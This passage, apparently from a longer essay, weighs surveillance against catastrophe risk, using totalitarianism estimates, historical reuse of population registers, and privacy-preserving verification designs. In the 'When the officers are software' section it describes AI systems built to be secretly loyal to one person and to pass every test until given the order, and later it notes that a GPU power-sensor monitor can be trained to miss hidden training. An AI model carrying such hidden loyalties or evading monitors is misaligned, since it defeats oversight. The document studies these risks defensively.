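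Research on modern dictatorships offers some evidence that surveillance helps them survive. In *The Digital Dictators* (2020), the political scientists Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright studied 91 dictatorships that had lasted more than a year, 37 of which collapsed between 2000 and 2017. On average, the survivors had used significantly more digital repression, which includes censorship and internet shutdowns as well as surveillance. This is only a correlation, and a rich, stable dictatorship that can afford more equipment might have survived without it.

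The economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman came closer to showing cause and effect in *AI-tocracy* (2023), a study of China. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. But fewer protests do not necessarily make a regime last longer. If Caplan is right, protesters were never the main threat, and what matters most is whether surveillance can keep reformers from reaching the top, which neither study measured.

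### Caplan's probabilities

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. His estimate drops to 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25 percent if it falls to one. These figures imply that he gave a single world government at most about a 20 percent chance, since anything higher would push the total above 5 percent.

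Caplan offers his numbers as guesses that make disagreement clearer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* considers the risk much lower than 5 percent, because most long-lasting totalitarian regimes would not last forever. But Caplan's estimate is for a regime that lasts a thousand years, which is much easier. 80,000 Hours also gives surveillance more weight than Caplan does, and says it is unsure whether the added protection against threats such as advanced bioweapons would justify the risk to political freedom.

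The most useful part of Caplan's estimate is that totalitarianism is 250 times as likely under one world government as in a world of many countries. The lower estimate may not apply to Bostrom's proposal, which does not call for a world government but would not let any state refuse to monitor its citizens if one attacker could kill billions. The world could keep all its countries and still have nowhere for people to live unwatched. Some countries might remain free and prosperous enough to embarrass the others, but an opposition in exile would be under surveillance too.

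Caplan expected that a world government, if one ever formed, would begin democratically and decay later. In a 2006 paper, Bostrom had suggested that one country might instead use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest. Caplan thought it very unlikely that a country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough. But a guardian strong enough to block every rival would have managed this, so anyone who thinks such a guardian is feasible should take Bostrom's scenario more seriously than Caplan did.

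He also warns that exaggerated fears of doom could become the reason for creating a world government. He accepts that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. He wrote on Econlib in 2008, however, that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism.

### When the officers are software

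*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) points out that even dictators have relied on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. It argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this limit, because a leader could replace these people with systems loyal only to him. Strikes would have little effect if machines did the work, and the leader could eventually replace even the supporters who helped him take power.

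Suppose the government running a panopticon gives an illegal order that requires the cooperation of 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1 percent chance of telling a journalist. The chance that the order stays secret is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. If AI does the officers' work and only ten engineers know, each as likely to talk as an officer, the chance is about 90 percent. The first figure is too low, since people who work together and fear the same boss tend to keep quiet together. Still, a government that needs thousands of accomplices is more likely to be exposed than one that needs ten.

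In Caplan's analysis, totalitarian regimes softened when disillusioned officials rose to the top. AI systems that replaced those officials would not age, retire or envy the wealth of other countries. The ruler would still eventually die, but the successor would not have to come from a large party whose members might have doubts.

Davidson and colleagues describe two further dangers. Somebody could build AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person and behave well in every test until that person gives the order. Or a few officials could have exclusive access to AI that is better than any human at strategy, persuasion or hacking. They recommend that developers audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties, and that governments buy AI for critical work from several independent suppliers.

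AI could also make refusal more reliable. An AI that refused to compile lists of dissidents would have no livelihood to protect, and every copy would refuse. But someone has to decide what the AI refuses, and a government may pressure that person to decide differently.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that in January 2026 the department asked for unrestricted use of Claude for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous warfare.

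In March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the department cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. Some employees of its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it.

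Anthropic challenged its supply chain risk designation in two courts, under separate laws, and got opposite rulings. In August a judge in California called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude but blocked it from telling contractors to cut unrelated business with the company, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

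In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk, partly because Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The judges also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not to punish Anthropic for supporting AI regulation. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, but as of 20 November it had not decided.

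Todd Blanche, speaking for the government as attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". This is a serious argument, because voters can remove a president but not a company's managers, who might one day veto something the country needs. But "all lawful purposes" allows anything the law allows, and American agencies can lawfully buy a great deal of data about Americans. The court case was about who should control whether Claude could be used for mass domestic surveillance. It does not show that the Pentagon had used Claude that way or had decided to.

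So far, a supplier can refuse, but refusing has serious consequences for it and doesn't stop the customer from going elsewhere. If five companies could do the work and each had an independent 80 percent chance of refusing, all five would refuse only 33 percent of the time. That chance would fall further if the other companies saw the consequences for the first one that refused, which is roughly what Anthropic argued when it asked for the rehearing. A government could also download an open-weight model, which the developer cannot withdraw. One clear benefit of Anthropic's refusal was that the public found out about the dispute.

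### Deciding whether to build

A simple rule combines these considerations. Let *C* be the amount by which the system reduces the chance of catastrophe, *T* the amount by which it increases the chance of lasting tyranny, and *B* how bad the tyranny would be compared with the catastrophe. Build the system only if:

*C* > *T* × *B*

For a pessimistic estimate of *T*, suppose that enforcing the system everywhere leads to a single world government. *T* is then the difference between Caplan's figures of 25 percent and 0.1 percent, or about 25 percentage points over a thousand years. Suppose also that the system prevents 90 percent of catastrophes. The two examples below differ only in how common the danger is.

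| | Common danger | Rare danger |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of catastrophe without the system | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance over 1,000 years without the system | 63% | 9.5% |
| Chance over 1,000 years with the system | 9.5% | 1% |
| *C*, the risk removed | 54 points | 8.5 points |
| *T*, the risk added | 25 points | 25 points |
| Decision if both outcomes are equally bad | Build | Don't build |

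In the first example, the rule no longer favours surveillance if tyranny is more than about 2.2 times as bad as the catastrophe. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. Someone who disagrees might still think a thousand years of totalitarianism much worse than the death of 15 percent of humanity, which is Bostrom's minimum for devastation, because the survivors could recover. The rule therefore favours surveillance most when the catastrophe it prevents is extinction.

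The two risks are also partly linked. Caplan notes that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. A panopticon that turned into a tyranny might become worse at preventing the disasters that justified it.

The panopticon should also be compared with the best alternative, rather than with doing nothing. Suppose that DNA screening, clean air and secure software could together prevent 80 percent of the catastrophes in the first example. The risk over a thousand years would then be 18 percent without the panopticon. Even if the panopticon reduced that to 9.5 percent, it would remove less than 9 percentage points of catastrophe risk while adding 25 points of tyranny risk. The answer would then change to "don't build".

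## How later governments have reused surveillance systems

Caplan's probabilities for lasting tyranny are guesses. There is better evidence about repurposing, a smaller and more common event in which somebody uses a surveillance system or its data for something other than its original purpose.

Surveillance systems can be repurposed in three ways. A new regime can inherit a system along with the rest of the state. The same government can expand the system's use, usually because the data would help with a new priority. An enemy can also capture the system. Laws may restrain a government from expanding a system's use, but they won't stop an invading army from using what it captures.

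Some abusive systems worked as their builders intended. Seltzer and Anderson (2001), in *The Dark Side of Numbers*, quote a memoir about the San Carlos reservation in Arizona, where officials in 1884 counted the Native American inhabitants and issued numbered brass tags. Every man had to wear his tag at all times. This system resembles Bostrom's panopticon, but it was a tool of control from the start, so it doesn't show what happens to systems with better aims.

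### The Dutch population register

In the 1930s the Netherlands built one of Europe's most complete population registers. Each municipality kept a standard card for every resident, with details including address and religion. In 1938 H. W. Methorst, then head of the national statistics office, wrote that the system would follow people "from cradle to grave", simplify local administration and help social research.

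Germany conquered the Netherlands in five days in May 1940. By early 1941 J. L. Lentz, Methorst's successor as head of population registration, had adapted the system to create special registers of Jews and Gypsies. According to Seltzer and Anderson, these registers and the related identity cards played an important part in catching people for deportation to the death camps. About 73 percent of Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with 40 percent in Belgium and 25 percent in France.

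Around 140,000 Jews lived in the Netherlands. If registration explained the whole difference in Jewish death rates between the Netherlands and Belgium, it would account for about 46,000 deaths, but historians disagree about how much it explains. Bob Moore stresses the register. Others give more weight to the type of occupation, since the SS had more influence in the Netherlands than in Belgium, which had a military government. They also note that German troops did not occupy southern France until November 1942. Marnix Croes found that survival rates varied widely between Dutch municipalities, although the same registration system covered all of them. How hard the local police searched for people in hiding probably mattered too.

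A comparison within the Netherlands avoids some of these problems. Jewish refugees from Germany and elsewhere died at a lower rate than Dutch Jews under the same occupiers, and Seltzer and Anderson think the best explanation is that many refugees avoided registration. But people who had already fled the Nazis may also have been quicker to hide.

The French case shows that persecutors don't need an existing register if they have time to create one. In autumn 1940 the authorities ordered Jews in and around Paris to register, and the police used the resulting card index for the mass arrests of July 1942. The Dutch register probably made the killing faster and more thorough, though nobody can say by how much.

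Destroying the records was difficult once the occupiers controlled them. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry, but they destroyed only about 15 percent of the cards. Deportation trains had by then been running for eight months. In April 1944 British aircraft bombed the villa in The Hague that held the central identity card records, killing about 60 people.

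### Census tables, identity cards and iris scans

The US Census Bureau collected information about race in 1940 for ordinary statistics and promised to keep individual answers confidential. In early 1942 it gave the army tables that showed how many people of Japanese ancestry lived on each city block. The army used them to plan the removal of about 120,000 people, most of them American citizens, to internment camps. Soldiers could find people without having their names because the tables showed which blocks to search. Seltzer and Anderson call figures for such small areas "mesodata", which fall between national totals and records of named individuals.

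Congress suspended the confidentiality rule in March 1942. In 1943 the bureau also gave the Treasury the names of 79 people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area, according to documents that the same two researchers found decades later.

In the 1930s, Belgium introduced identity cards in Rwanda that recorded whether the holder was Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. Rwanda's governments kept them after independence. During the genocide of 1994, militias checked cards at roadblocks and killed people whose cards identified them as Tutsi. Many killers knew their victims, so the cards probably mattered most on the roads, where militias met strangers. A 1993 peace agreement called for removing ethnicity from the cards, but the government had not done so when the killing began.

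In Afghanistan, American forces scanned irises and fingerprints to recognize insurgents and check local employees. The Afghan government built its own databases, including a payroll system with about half a million records of soldiers and police. When the Taliban took power in August 2021, they seized some of the American scanners and gained control of the government's computers. They have since killed and detained many former soldiers and officials. It is unclear how often biometric records helped them identify these people, because they could also ask neighbours or read paper files.

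Even a forgotten scanner can be dangerous if it still holds people's records. In 2022, German security researchers bought an American scanner online for $68 and found records of 2,632 people on it. It had last been used in Afghanistan ten years earlier.

### Tax, health and licence-plate data

Since 2025 the US government has expanded the uses of several large data collections to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) find people to deport. These cases are much less severe than the earlier ones, and courts have been able to intervene.

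Congress restricted the sharing of tax records in 1976, after the Watergate scandal. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) agreed to share some of them with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for criminal investigations. The Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026) reports that ICE asked for the last known addresses of about 1.28 million people, and the IRS disclosed 47,289. By law, ICE had to supply each person's address with its request, but some of the addresses it supplied read "Unknown Address". In about 90 percent of the matches, the IRS checked only the name and taxpayer number, and accepted any five- or nine-digit number as a postcode.

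In February 2026, a federal appeals court in Washington found that the agreement itself was probably lawful, because the tax code lets the IRS disclose addresses in response to a proper request. In September, it found that the procedure the IRS had used was probably unlawful, because it did not require the taxpayer's address or limit disclosure to officials working personally on each case. One ICE employee had received all of the roughly 47,000 responses. According to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*, the judges objected that the IRS had processed millions of records without individual review.

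The two rulings allow this kind of reuse but make it slow. If an official needed half an hour to prepare each request, 1.28 million requests would take 640,000 hours, about a year's work for 320 officials. This paperwork can protect people as long as courts require humans to do it.

In February, a judge in Massachusetts ordered ICE not to use the tax data it already had. The government has appealed. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Community Economic Development Center of Southeastern Massachusetts v. Scott Bessent* reports that the Social Security Administration had also given ICE tens of thousands of immigrants' addresses.

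A 2025 agreement would also give ICE the personal data of nearly 80 million patients in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes, according to Fortune (2026). ICE had barred the use of health data for immigration enforcement but rescinded that policy. A group of states sued, and in December a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, allowed ICE to receive only basic details, such as addresses and birth dates, about immigrants in those states who lacked lawful status. He set no limits for the 28 states that had not sued, according to Bangor Daily News (2026).

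Chhabria's order took effect on 6 January 2026. The next day, health officials sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. ICE passed it to Palantir, a data analytics company whose ELITE app shows agents the addresses of people they may deport (Joffe-Block, 2026, *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*). ICE was supposed to delete the file, but after health officials mistakenly sent it again in July, a wider search found that half a dozen ICE users still had copies of the original. An ICE official said it was technically difficult to be sure of finding every version. Palantir told NPR it had purged the data.

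Finding every copy of a file gets harder as the number of copies grows. If investigators have a 95 percent chance of finding each copy, their chance of finding all of them is 60 percent for ten copies and only 8 percent for fifty. In September, Judge Chhabria also excluded immigrants with valid visas from the Medicaid data ICE could access, according to *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data* in Becker's, but anyone who had already seen an address could still remember it.

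Licence-plate cameras show how local systems can become national ones. Flock Safety markets its cameras mainly to towns that want to solve crimes such as carjacking, and police in one place can often search data from many others. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found that local police were searching the network for ICE, which had no contract with Flock. Ford School STPP (2026), a policy programme at the University of Michigan, reports that ICE later signed a contract with the company. Police departments in Virginia had said they would not use their cameras for immigration enforcement. But the logs of just two of the state's systems contained nearly 3,000 searches with terms such as "ICE" or "deportee", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.

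Local rules have had mixed results. California restricts the sharing of license plate data, and in October 2025 it sued the city of El Cajon for giving the data to agencies in more than two dozen other states (CalMatters, 2025). The case was still in court a year later. The Marin County sheriff settled a similar lawsuit in 2022, but his office had reportedly resumed sharing by 2024, according to *Marin County Sheriff's Office Shared Automated License Plate Reader Information*, a press release from the ACLU of Northern California, one of the groups behind that lawsuit.

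Courts disagree about whether police need a warrant to search license plate records. In October 2026 a California judge dismissed a challenge to warrantless searches in San José, which has more than 500 cameras. He followed an earlier ruling that drivers can't expect privacy on public streets (Menconi, 2026, *Judge hands San Jose win in license plate reader case*). Around the same time, a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that an officer's warrantless search of a nationwide plate database violated the US Constitution (Gougherty, 2026, *Federal judge rules warrantless Flock ALPR search unconstitutional as national opposition grows*). Some cities are getting rid of their plate readers without waiting for the courts. *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (Michigan Public, 2026) describes residents who want the cameras gone because they fear that local data helps federal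 deportations.

### Systems that came to an end

Britain's wartime government introduced identity cards in 1939 for rationing, conscription and a few other purposes, and by 1950 some 39 government agencies used the records. After a motorist named Clarence Willcock refused to show his card to a policeman, a senior judge hearing his case in 1951 criticized the police for routinely demanding cards in peacetime. The government abolished the cards in 1952, but the National Health Service kept using the underlying register.

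The British Parliament created a National Identity Register in 2006 to hold photographs, fingerprints and personal details. About 15,000 people had identity cards by the time a new government, which had promised to scrap the scheme, came to power in 2010. By February 2011 officials had destroyed the register, including about 500 hard disks. The scheme was easy to end because it was new, few people depended on it and officials knew where the data was. In September 2025 a later British government announced plans for a national digital identity.

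For more than a decade, mostly in secret, the US National Security Agency collected metadata on most Americans' phone calls in bulk to look for terrorists. It kept each record for five years. Snowden's leaks exposed the programme in 2013, and a federal oversight board found no case in which it had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015 an appeals court ruled it unlawful, and Congress replaced it with a system in which phone companies kept the records and the agency requested some of them. The agency abandoned that system in 2019.

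East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and even more informants in a country of 16 million. When its officers began destroying files in late 1989, citizens occupied its offices to stop them. About 111 kilometres of files survived. Since 1992 a German law has let people read what the Stasi wrote about them, with other people's private details blacked out. They have made more than three million requests.

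Public-sector employers also checked the Stasi's files for former informants, which many victims wanted, and the CIA used a copy of the foreign branch's card index to identify East German spies. Repurposing is therefore not always wrong. But in early 1990 the activists who oversaw the Stasi's dissolution agreed to destroy many of its computer tapes, which were much faster to search than paper files, partly because they feared that somebody else would use them.

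### What made reuse easy

The systems that ended had many of the same features as those that governments or enemies reused.

| System | Identified individuals? | Easy to search widely? | Sensitive information | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch register | Yes | Fairly, because the cards were uniform | Religion | Enemy reused it |
| US census of 1940 | Not in the block tables | Yes | Race | Same government reused it |
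| Rwandan identity cards | Yes | No, people carried them | Ethnicity | Later regime reused them |
| Afghan biometrics | Yes | Partly | Work for the old government | Enemy captured them, extent of use unclear |
| US tax and Medicaid data | Yes | Yes | Addresses, and immigration status in Medicaid | Same government reused them |
| US licence-plate data | Indirectly | Yes, through a shared network | Travel | Same government reused it |
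| British register of 2006 | Yes | Yes | Fingerprints | Government destroyed it |
| US phone records | Indirectly | Yes | Contacts | Government ended the programme |
| Stasi files | Yes | Fairly, through card indexes | Politics and private life | Germany opened them |

The outcome depended heavily on whether a system's opponents could act in time. British voters, American judges and East German crowds had months or years, while Dutch officials had five days during an invasion.

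The features still matter because they make reuse easier. Names and current addresses are the most useful to anyone who wants to arrest people. Central storage is less important because a common format or a shared search tool can have the same effect. The Dutch cards, for example, were spread across municipalities, and Flock's customers are separate police departments.

The risk of keeping data for a long time depends on the type of data. If 10 percent of people move each year, only about 59 percent of addresses are still correct after five years. A person's ancestry and fingerprints hardly change, so old records of them remain dangerous. The most dangerous information was often unnecessary for the original purpose. For example, Dutch officials could have delivered most services without recording anyone's religion.

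### How often does reuse happen?

These cases can show that reuse is possible and how it works, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens, because researchers and journalists look for abuses and rarely write about systems that nobody misused, such as an ordinary census.

Seltzer and Anderson list ten documented cases in which population data was misused, or in which there were attempts to develop data systems in ways likely to lead to misuse. Six are from the Holocaust. As a rough illustration, suppose that 100 countries kept population data for 100 years and that these were the only serious cases. The yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000 per country, or roughly 10 percent over a century. The true figure could be higher because some misuse stays secret. The cases are also too closely connected to treat as ten separate events, and a panopticon would give a bad government far more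 information than a census does.

Milder reuse is more common. The US government reused tax, health and licence-plate data within about two years, despite laws that restricted some of it. A guardian's designers should therefore expect someone to try to widen its purpose, even if they think catastrophic misuse is unlikely.

### Would records of chips be as dangerous?

A register of AI chips would be of little use for rounding up a minority, because it mostly describes machines. Someone who captured it would learn where the big data centres are and which companies own them, but not anyone's religion, illnesses or political opinions.

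Lists of data centres or laboratories would be more useful for attacking their owners than for persecuting individuals. They could help a state choose targets for bombing or industrial espionage. During the UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used the inspectors' presence to eavesdrop on Iraqi military communications, which had nothing to do with the inspectors' task. When this became public in early 1999, it damaged the inspectors' credibility, and Iraq did not let UN weapons inspectors return until 2002. The victims of similar misuse would mostly be governments and companies, which can defend themselves better than a persecuted family can, but they might refuse to let inspectors in.

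Surveillance records are more dangerous when they name people. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would track leading AI researchers and their employers, and a hostile regime could use such a list to decide whom to recruit, threaten or kill. Logs of what people ask AI systems would be worse, because they could reveal the beliefs, illnesses and plans of much of the population. Technical designs might limit what each record exposes. A simpler precaution would be to count the chips first and collect names only where there are discrepancies.

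## Monitoring designs that protect privacy

A bomb-sniffing dog can check a suitcase for explosives without revealing what else is in it. The owner loses almost no privacy, and the search produces no list of the contents that a later government could reuse. Some researchers want to monitor warheads, DNA orders and data centres in a similar way.

### Structured transparency

Structured transparency arranges information flows so that each party learns only the facts it needs for an agreed purpose. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) give the sniffer dog as an example in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A secret ballot is another, since everyone learns the totals but nobody learns how anyone else voted.

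Monitoring systems that protect privacy are hard to build because anyone who receives a copy of some information can usually use it however they like. Facts also come bundled together, so a barman who needs only a customer's age also sees her name and address on her driving licence. An outside auditor could check the licence for him, but the auditor would then see all the same information and would need oversight too.

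Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, which they illustrate with a letter:

- **Input privacy:** people can process information without seeing it, as a postman delivers a sealed envelope.
- **Output privacy:** the recipient can't work out more than the sender meant to reveal, because the sender left sensitive details out of the letter.
- **Input verification:** the recipient can check where the information came from, as with a signature.
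- **Output verification:** the recipient can check that nobody tampered with the information on the way, as with a wax seal.
- **Flow governance:** nobody can change the arrangement without the agreed permission, as with a safe-deposit box that needs several keys.

### The technical methods

Many of these designs use a hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding a second file with the same hash isn't feasible. A company can therefore give an inspector the hash today and the file next year, and the inspector can tell whether the company altered the file.

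A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to convince a colour-blind friend that two balls, one red and one green, have different colours, without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You say whether he swapped them. If you saw no difference, you would guess right half the time and pass 20 rounds only about once in a million attempts.

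Secure multiparty computation lets several people calculate a result from numbers they keep secret. Three colleagues might want to know their average salary. Ann earns 30,000, so she splits that into three random parts, say 70,000, −55,000 and 15,000, keeps one and gives one to each of the others. They do the same with their own salaries. Each then adds up the three parts she holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to the total of the salaries, and none of them reveals an individual salary. With only two colleagues, however, each could work out the other's salary from the average, a failure of output privacy that no encryption could fix.

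Trusted hardware is faster, but its users have to trust its maker. Two hospitals that want to know how many patients they share could send encrypted lists to a chip with a sealed-off area that even the computer's owner can't read. The chip decrypts the lists there, counts the matches, and releases only the number and a signed statement of which program it ran. Some AI chips already offer this under the name "confidential computing". Such chips have a poor security record. According to Baker and colleagues, Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies.

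### Checking a warhead without seeing inside

If a state promises to dismantle 500 warheads, inspectors need to know that the objects it takes apart are real. An ordinary scan could tell them, but it would also reveal the design. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to compare two warheads without revealing what either looks like inside:

1. The inspectors choose a reference warhead that they trust, for example by picking one at random from a deployed missile.
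2. The host state secretly loads sets of neutron detectors with a "negative" of the warhead. If 300 neutrons would pass through the warhead at some spot, the detector there starts with a count of 700.
3. The inspectors decide at random which set of detectors goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object they are testing.
4. Neutrons pass through both objects. If both are genuine, every detector ends up at about 1,000, and the inspectors see a blank.

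*ZKPs* (2020), a survey of zero-knowledge methods, compares the result to laying a photographic positive over its negative, which gives a flat grey. If the object is a fake, the two don't cancel and an image appears. The host could prepare a second negative to match the fake, but it wouldn't know where the inspectors would put it. A cheating host therefore has at most a 50 percent chance of passing each test, and at most about a one in a thousand chance of passing ten.

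Random noise could still reveal the design. A count that averages 300 typically varies by about 17, the square root of 300. If the host always set the starting count to exactly 700, the total would also vary by only about 17, and an inspector who repeated the test could infer the 300 from that variation. The host therefore has to let the starting count vary too, so that the total varies by about 32, as any count that averages 1,000 does.

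*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) showed that the comparison works on arrangements of metal cubes. A fake might have the right shape but contain the wrong isotope of uranium, so other physicists tested a method that tells isotopes apart (*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, 2017). No arms treaty uses either method yet.

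### Screening DNA orders without reading them

SecureDNA, a free screening system, has to keep two secrets. Customers' orders may contain valuable trade secrets, and a complete list of dangerous sequences would help an attacker. It handles an order roughly as follows:

1. The DNA supplier's computer cuts the order into overlapping pieces of 30 letters. An order of 1,000 letters gives 971 pieces.
2. It scrambles each piece and sends the results to several key servers. Each server holds part of a secret key and applies it to the piece without being able to read it.
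3. The supplier's computer combines the replies and removes its own scrambling. This leaves a coded version of each piece that nobody could have made without the key servers.
4. The computer compares the coded pieces with a database of hazards coded in the same way. If one matches, the supplier holds the order until the customer shows that she has permission.

An ordinary hash would not be enough to protect the list, because anyone who stole the database could hash every piece of every published virus and see which ones were on it. With SecureDNA, a thief would have to query the key servers for each guess, and the servers can limit how many requests they answer. The supplier still knows what the customer ordered, because it has to make the DNA, but the screening service does not.

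*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, a paper by the developers of SecureDNA, reports that the system screened 67 million base pairs of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025) calls it the first screening system that is both fully private and cryptographically verifiable, but notes that an attacker could still bypass it with a synthesis machine that costs less than $50,000.

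### Checking how a company trained its AI

Inspectors who want to know whether a company trained a forbidden model would ideally look at its data and code, which are among its most valuable secrets. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way around this:

1. At random moments, each AI chip pauses briefly and records a hash of the model weights in its memory.
2. The company keeps a full record of the training, including the data, the settings and copies of the model at various stages. It gives the inspectors only hashes of this record.
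3. The inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. The company loads the real files into a small computer cluster that both sides trust. The cluster checks that the files match the hashes, repeats a few stretches of the training and tests whether the model broke any rules. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

If one chip in 1,000 holds evidence of a forbidden training run, inspectors who examine *n* chips have a 1 − 0.999ⁿ chance of finding at least one such chip. They need to examine about 2,300 chips for a 90 percent chance. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would have a 90 percent chance of catching a run of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world within a month of its end. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

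The estimate assumes a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That is about 30 million H100-equivalents, not far above the 22 million that existed at the end of 2025. Better algorithms would also increase the work. If the compute needed to train the same model falls each year to a sixth of the previous year's amount, training involves a sixth as many chips, so the world would need about 1,400 inspectors after one year and 8,400 after two.

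Parts of the plan don't work yet. Researchers have found ways to fake training records that fool earlier versions of the test, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and he knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt. He left out home computers because policing them would be "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

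*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, develops the idea for rival states. The hashes could be produced by chips with confidential computing, or by taps on the network cables that hash the data passing through. States could in principle use both, so that a cheat would have to defeat two unrelated systems.

Either way, the states would need a neutral data centre to examine the real files. Both would inspect and guard the building, and nothing would go in or out unless both agreed. The files would arrive encrypted with a key from each side, so neither could read them on the way. The inspecting state could also withhold its key until it got satisfactory answers. A company that had spent heavily on a model would have a strong reason to cooperate, because it couldn't use the model until the check was over. If automatic tests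 were inconclusive, a human assessor could look at the secrets and then live apart from most of society for a while.

Engineers began to work out detailed designs in 2026. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between a data centre and the outside world. An auditor would hold only hashes of the data and could later demand that the operator send the matching data to a private facility for checking. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that several different trusted machines should repeat each calculation, so that a hidden fault in one would make its results differ from the others'.

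A sensor on a power cable may need even less information. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew while it was idle, answering requests or training. A program trained only on recordings of permitted work detected all 188 periods in which he hid training among ordinary requests, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

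One false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, but at the observed rate, 100,000 chips would raise about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors could probably ignore most of these, since a large training run would set off many chips at once. A more serious problem is that an operator can secretly train a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like. The program can then learn to accept training as normal, and Kimpson found that it can miss hidden training without any outward sign that something is wrong.

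### What exists and what it costs

| Part | Status in December 2026 | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SecureDNA | Running since late 2022 | Free |
| Warhead comparison | Laboratory tests on stand-ins | Unknown |
| Confidential computing on AI chips | On sale, with doubtful security | $120 billion to replace 4 million H100s if they prove too weak |
| Network taps | Published designs | Unknown, but development might take only months |
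| Power sensors | Small prototype | Unknown at full scale |
| Random chip inspections | Proposal | About 232 inspectors on Shavit's assumptions |
| Data centre trusted by both sides | Proposal | Unknown |

Baker and colleagues calculated the $120 billion by multiplying 4 million chips by a price of $30,000 each. Running costs also matter. Shavit notes that companies would accept a 1 percent increase in training costs much more readily than a 20 percent increase.

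Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules about what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They thought work on the neutral data centre could start at once, though they knew of no published solution to its security problems. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who says he is not an expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off, and that verification tools would make it possible to switch them back on. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a team of professional attackers to test such tools and publish the results, including the failures.

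A less ambitious scheme could start sooner. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log what they use their chips for and publish a summary. They admit that the basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but think that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 percent of a company's compute. That is accurate enough to check whether a company has cut its research on more capable models from 66 to 20 percent of its compute, as in their example, but far too loose to enforce a ban. For a company with 15 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, 6 percent would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft treaty in three and a half hours.

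### Three keys out of five

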